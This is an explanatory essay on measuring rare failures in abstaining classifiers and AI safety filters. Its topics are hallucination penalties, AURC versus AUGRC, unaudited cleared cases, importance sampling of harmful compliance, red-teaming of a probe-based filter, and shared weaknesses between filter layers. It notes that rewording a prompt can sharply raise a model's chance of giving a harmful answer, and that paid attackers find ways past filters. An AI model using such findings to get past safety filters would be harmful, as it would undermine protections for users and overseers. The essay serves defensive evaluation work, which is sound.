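The penalty can also determine which model ranks first. The table uses the October results, and its last column shows what each model would have scored with a 9-point penalty for each wrong answer. The figures for Opus 5.5 in the first and last columns are calculated from its net score and hallucination rate.

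| Model | No penalty (accuracy) | Penalty of 1 (net score) | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | 48 | about −91 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 54 | about 16 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 46 | about 29 |

A different model scores highest under each penalty. The last column is somewhat unfair to Opus, which might have declined more questions if it had been told that a wrong answer would lose 9 points. But a user who needs 90% confidence and doesn't say so would be better off with Argon, even though it gives the fewest correct answers of the three.

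Companies also publish their own rates. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the models' performance, which may well be true. Its measure differs from Artificial Analysis's, so comparing OpenAI's 2% for Astra with Argon's 4% does not show that Astra guesses less.

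## Measuring a system whose failures are almost never seen

Most measures of abstaining classifiers come from research on tests with many errors, such as tests of factual questions, and they work badly when errors are very rare. A good air-defence system or content filter may make a disastrous mistake less than once a year, and its operator may never find out.

### Two systems with the same curve

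The risk-coverage curve is the standard way to show how well a classifier abstains. An evaluator sorts the test cases by the system's confidence, then lets the system decide only the top case, then the top two, and so on until it decides them all. At each step, the curve plots the selective risk, which is the error rate on the decided cases. The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of these error rates, so a smaller area is better.

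Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, found that this average, AURC, gives too much weight to a few confident errors. An error at the top of the ranking counts at every step, even when the system has decided very few cases. In a test of 1,000 cases, an error on the most confident answer adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error on the 500th. On one set of photos, AURC favoured a method that was less accurate than its rival and worse at ranking its errors, because a few of the rival's 446 errors were very confident ones on ambiguous or wrongly labelled photos.

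Their alternative, AUGRC, is the area under a curve of "generalized" risk, which has a different denominator:

selective risk = errors among decided cases ÷ decided cases

generalized risk = errors among decided cases ÷ all cases

AUGRC is the share of all cases that the system decides wrongly, averaged over every possible coverage. With this measure, an error on the most confident answer counts only twice as much as one on the 500th most confident. Switching to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six data sets.

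*On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) considered AUGRC but kept a measure based on AURC to emphasise the most confident answers. This is reasonable for a dangerous class, where confident misses are the hardest to catch. But neither AURC nor AUGRC reveals much about a very rare class. If a system received a million cases, 100 of them from the rare class, and cleared all 100 with complete confidence, those misses would add at most 0.0001 to AUGRC.

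The area under the curve also averages over coverage levels that nobody will use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) warns that a method can have the better area because it does well at 50% to 70% coverage, yet miss more critical cases at 80%, which may be the level a hospital uses.

Suppose two systems each receive a million cases, 100 of them rare, and make errors at the same places in their confidence rankings. Their curves and both areas are identical. The table compares the systems when each abstains on 10,000 cases and reviewers catch 80% of the rare cases they receive.

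| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among 990,000 decided cases | 50 | 50 |
| Selective risk | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| False alarms | 45 | 5 |
| Misses | 5 | 45 |
| Rare cases decided | 60 | 90 |
| Class-conditional selective error, rare class | 8% | 50% |
| 95% confidence interval for that error | 3% to 18% | 39% to 61% |
| Rare cases missed after review | 13 | 47 |

A report on a rare class needs to give errors and abstentions separately for each true class, along with the number of rare cases behind each figure. It should also include the outcomes of cases the system handed to reviewers. Some measures ignore these outcomes. Traub and colleagues describe one that sets the errors on reviewed cases to zero, as if reviewers were always right. Hendrickx and colleagues list another that counts a rejection as a success whenever the model would have been wrong, whatever the reviewer then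 decides.

An evaluator could compute AUGRC with a different definition of error, counting each miss as 10,000 false alarms. That would separate the two systems clearly, but system A's result would depend almost entirely on five cases.

### Nobody checks what the system clears

Calculating any of these figures requires knowing the true class of every case, which operators of deployed systems seldom do. Reviewers check the cases the system flags or defers, but usually not those it clears. In the earlier example of a million exchanges, the filter refused 500, of which nine were dangerous. Its operator could check all 500 and learn exactly how many refusals were mistakes, but not whether the filter had missed one dangerous exchange or 1,000.

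Medical statisticians call this verification bias, and machine-learning researchers call it the selective labels problem. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) points out that researchers cannot determine the error rate within each true class from selectively labeled data without further assumptions.

Missing labels can also make a model learn to predict the wrong thing. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three ECG models on patients whose doctors had ordered an invasive examination of their heart arteries. The models predicted who would get a stent or bypass operation within 10 days. Among the examined patients, they scored 0.74 to 0.77 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. Among untested patients, they scored 0.38 to 0.48 at predicting a major cardiac event within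 30 days, worse than chance.

Doctors rarely order the examination for someone with a normal ECG unless something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. Suppose 2% of people with normal ECGs have a disease that the ECG cannot show, and doctors examine half of the people with the disease but only 2% of those without it. About 34% of the examined patients with normal ECGs would then have the disease, compared with 1% of the unexamined ones. A model trained on the examined patients would therefore predict a higher risk of disease when the ECG is normal.

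The results fit this explanation. A model trained to detect unstable angina, which can occur without ECG changes, scored 0.31 among untested patients, while models trained on conditions visible on an ECG scored 0.68 to 0.71. Cardiac events are an imperfect substitute for a diagnosis, though, because some patients with missed disease have no event within 30 days and some events have other causes.

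### Auditing cleared cases

The direct solution is to have people check a random sample of cleared cases. Social media companies do something similar. Facebook (2019) explains that its measure of the prevalence of harmful content includes content nobody has detected or reported. Google's *Transparency Report* describes sending reviewers a sample of YouTube views to estimate the share that go to videos that break the rules.

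This is much harder when violations are extremely rare. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one cleared case in a million is a miss, auditors would have to check about three million cleared cases without finding one, by the rule of three. At 400 reviews a day, that would take one person more than 30 years. Even a system with only one miss per 10 million cleared cases would have a 26% chance of failing this test by having at least one miss in the sample.

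The auditors also have to recognise a miss when they see one. If they overlooked 30% of misses, as people did in Wolfe's experiment when 1% of the pictures contained a target, the audit would need about 4.3 million cases. They might well overlook more, since misses would be far rarer than the targets in that experiment.

A filter that passes the audit could also still miss a substantial share of the dangerous cases, because they are so rare. If 10 cases in a million are dangerous, a filter that clears everything has only 10 misses per million cleared cases, and a filter with one miss per million still misses 10% of the dangerous cases.

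AI can make audits cheaper. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that uses machine learning to help choose the sample and a language model to label it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company's next reports will also use AI tools to measure prevalence. The labelling model may miss the same cases as the filter, so people should check a random sample of the cases the model labels harmless.

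Auditors can also concentrate on the cases most likely to be misses. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes sorting content into bands by classifier score and checking a random sample from each band. The estimate for the whole is then:

estimated misses = sum over all bands of (cases in the band × share of checked cases that are misses)

This estimate is unbiased even if the classifier is poor, because people make the final judgement. A poor classifier only makes the audit less efficient.

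Suppose a filter has cleared a million cases, 10 of which are misses. Eight of the misses are among the 10,000 cases with scores just below the lower limit, and two are among the other 990,000. If auditors checked 20,000 cases at random, they would find 0.2 misses on average. If they checked all 10,000 cases near the limit and a random 10,000 of the others, they would find the eight near the limit but probably neither of the other two.

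Finding those eight would be a good reason to lower the limit. But if auditors checked 10,000 of the remaining 990,000 cases and found no misses, the 95% upper bound would still be about 300 misses among the 990,000. Checking more cases near the limit cannot lower that bound. The system would be confident in its wrong answers on these cases, such as a new missile that resembles an airliner, so auditors would have no reason to check them based on its score.

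### Making failures more common

To measure rare failures, evaluators of language models can change the model so that it fails more often, then correct for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) shows why they might need to. The open model Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it answered each one once. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them.

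To estimate such small probabilities with fewer samples, they altered the model's activations to make it more willing to help. They then gave each harmful answer from the altered model a weight:

weight = probability under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model

Importance sampling estimates a rare failure rate by sampling from a model altered to fail more often, then weighting each failure to correct for the alteration. A failure that is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original counts as a thousandth of a failure. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) also raises the failure rate and then infers the original rate from the results. Of its 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

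This approach, like an audit near the threshold, can miss failures in unexpected places. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that estimates can be very unreliable if the altered model seldom produces a kind of failure that the original model produces.

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that errors on maths questions cluster. On one type of question, about 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, were on questions containing the fraction 2/7. Testing the error-prone questions more heavily reduced the number of tests needed by a factor of up to 156. But the method needs some observed failures to identify which questions are error-prone, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and question type that produced too few. For a rare and catastrophic class, there may be no observed failures to use.

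### Planted cases, paid attackers and near misses

Airports measure how well screeners find threats by planting images of them. Software adds stored X-ray images of weapons to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags, then tells the screener whether there was a planted threat. If an airport planted 1,000 threats and its screeners found 900, the catch rate for threats of that kind would be between 88% and 92% with 95% confidence. Real bombs are far too rare to give such a precise figure. But the planted images may not be realistic. In one sample, about a quarter had visible artefacts, which could make a threat easier or harder to spot than a real one.

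An operator can test the whole system by sending a planted dangerous request as an ordinary user's message, since the filter might clear it and no reviewer would see it. Adding the request directly to the reviewers' queue tests only the reviewers. The share of planted requests caught can also help estimate how many real ones were missed. If the system catches 90% of planted requests and nine real ones, it has probably missed about one real request. But if real attackers are cleverer than whoever wrote the planted requests, it may have missed many more.

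Companies also pay outsiders to attack their systems (red-teaming). Attackers may find failures that no one thought to plant, but their results measure how hard failures are to find, not how often they occur in ordinary use. Outsiders found one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's probe-based filter in about 1,736 hours, but at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as one per 370 hours. At the observed rate, 1,000 equally skilled attackers working for 10 hours each would find about six.

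A bounty, a reward for reporting a flaw, can also help estimate how much a flaw costs to find. If nobody claims a well-publicised bounty of $50,000, finding a flaw probably costs more than that for people willing to sell it to the company. An unclaimed bounty provides little reassurance about a government or terrorist group that would rather use the flaw than report it.

Incident reports describe real failures, but they cannot give a failure rate without a count of the failures that nobody noticed. They are more useful for learning how failures happen. The Tornado inquiry, for example, found that the criteria for classifying a target as a missile were too broad and that communications equipment was missing.

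Near misses can provide similar lessons before anyone dies, as when the USS Gettysburg's second missile narrowly missed a friendly jet. An organisation that defers cases can record near misses such as a dangerous request that one reviewer cleared and another caught. A sudden rise in near misses is a reason to investigate. But a unit that reports few may be less willing to report them, so the count is a poor way to compare units.

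### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Even a test without failures can be informative if some cases came close. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that a model would give a harmful answer to each query. They then studied how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added more queries. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that for large n

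log(−log Q(n)) = constant − slope × log n

Suppose the riskiest one in 100 queries has a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries. For the riskiest one in a million, the exponent would be about 1.2, which is a probability of around 6.5%. The forecast is sensitive to small differences in the data. If the figure for one in 1,000 were 10⁻⁴·⁵ instead, the forecast would be about 1.3%.

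Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest values in each test set. Their forecasts for the single riskiest query in much larger sets were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a scoring method that can penalise them more heavily.

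To save computation, Jones and colleagues mostly forecast the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. They acknowledge that a model can give the same dangerous information in other words. In a smaller test that counted harmful answers more broadly, the forecasts were still fairly accurate.

A model's failure rate can also depend on how a question is worded. Angell and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes and estimated the probability of a harmful answer at about one in eight million. For one paraphrase, it was 28%. A forecast based on one wording may therefore not hold for another.

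Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for query sets up to 1,000 times as large as the test set, always with queries from the same source. They acknowledge that real attackers may adapt to the model. The same approach might help estimate how low a filter's scores for dangerous requests can go, but it could not predict the score of a new kind of attack.

### Why testing cannot prove the lowest failure rates

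*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) calculates how long engineers would need to test software for uses such as flight control. A typical requirement might be a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a 10-hour flight, which means an average of about 10 billion hours between failures. Engineers testing one copy would wait, on average, more than a million years to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait an average of 114 years.

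Fixing errors and extrapolating the improvement does not solve the problem. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 errors to meet the requirement, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Classifiers are easier to test in one respect, because they can process inputs much faster in a test than they receive them in use. A content filter, for example, can run through millions of stored requests faster than users would send them. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work for such systems. The obstacle is getting enough rare cases with known answers. Supporting a limit of one miss in a million, for instance, would take three million requests for help with a pandemic virus.

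Less ambitious targets avoid this problem. Demonstrating the cardiologists' target of 99% sensitivity takes only 299 heart attacks without a miss. Butler and Finelli's argument is therefore a strong objection to claims of one failure in a million or a billion, but a weak one to most medical targets.

### Can independent layers fill the gap?

One proposal is to test each filter separately instead of testing the whole system to such a low failure rate. If two filters each miss 1% of dangerous requests and their errors are independent, together they miss 0.01%. Showing that each filter meets the 1% limit takes about 300 requests, whereas testing the pair against a 0.01% limit takes about 30,000. The smaller tests can replace the larger one because the errors are assumed to be independent.

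If the two filters share a weakness, the calculation can be badly wrong. Suppose half of the requests that get past one filter are in a language that neither filter understands. The pair would then miss at least 0.5% of dangerous requests, 50 times the calculated rate.

Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than if their errors had been independent. The errors of OpenAI's prompt and answer checks in cybersecurity seem to overlap in the same way.

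Testing can reveal a shared weakness but cannot rule one out at very low failure rates. Suppose two versions of a program each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure.

Engineers can also support a safety claim with a structured argument that sets out the evidence and assumptions behind it. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends keeping this analysis manageable by designing systems with few interacting components and a structure that suits mathematical proof. A proof could show that a battery never fires without an operator's authorisation, or that every answer passes through a filter before a user sees it. It could not show that the filter recognises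 every dangerous answer, because nobody has a complete mathematical definition of a dangerous answer.

Such arguments are valuable, but they do not justify a failure rate of one in a billion. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding systems, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Butler and Finelli see two unappealing options, which are to accept a less demanding requirement or to give up on proving by experiment that a system meets the original one.

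Layers of protection are most convincing when they would fail for different reasons. A safe return corridor protects a friendly jet even if the radar software misclassifies it, provided the battery respects the corridor. A limit on attempts slows an attacker even if the filter's scores are wrong. Two filters trained on the same examples give much less reason to expect independent errors.

Evaluators can look for shared weaknesses by testing each layer on cases that got past another. Natural cases are scarce, since a filter that misses 1% of dangerous requests lets through only 30 of every 3,000. Paid attackers can produce them much faster. If a second filter stops most of the attacks that beat the first, the two probably do not share all their weaknesses, but this test does not measure how often they fail in ordinary use.
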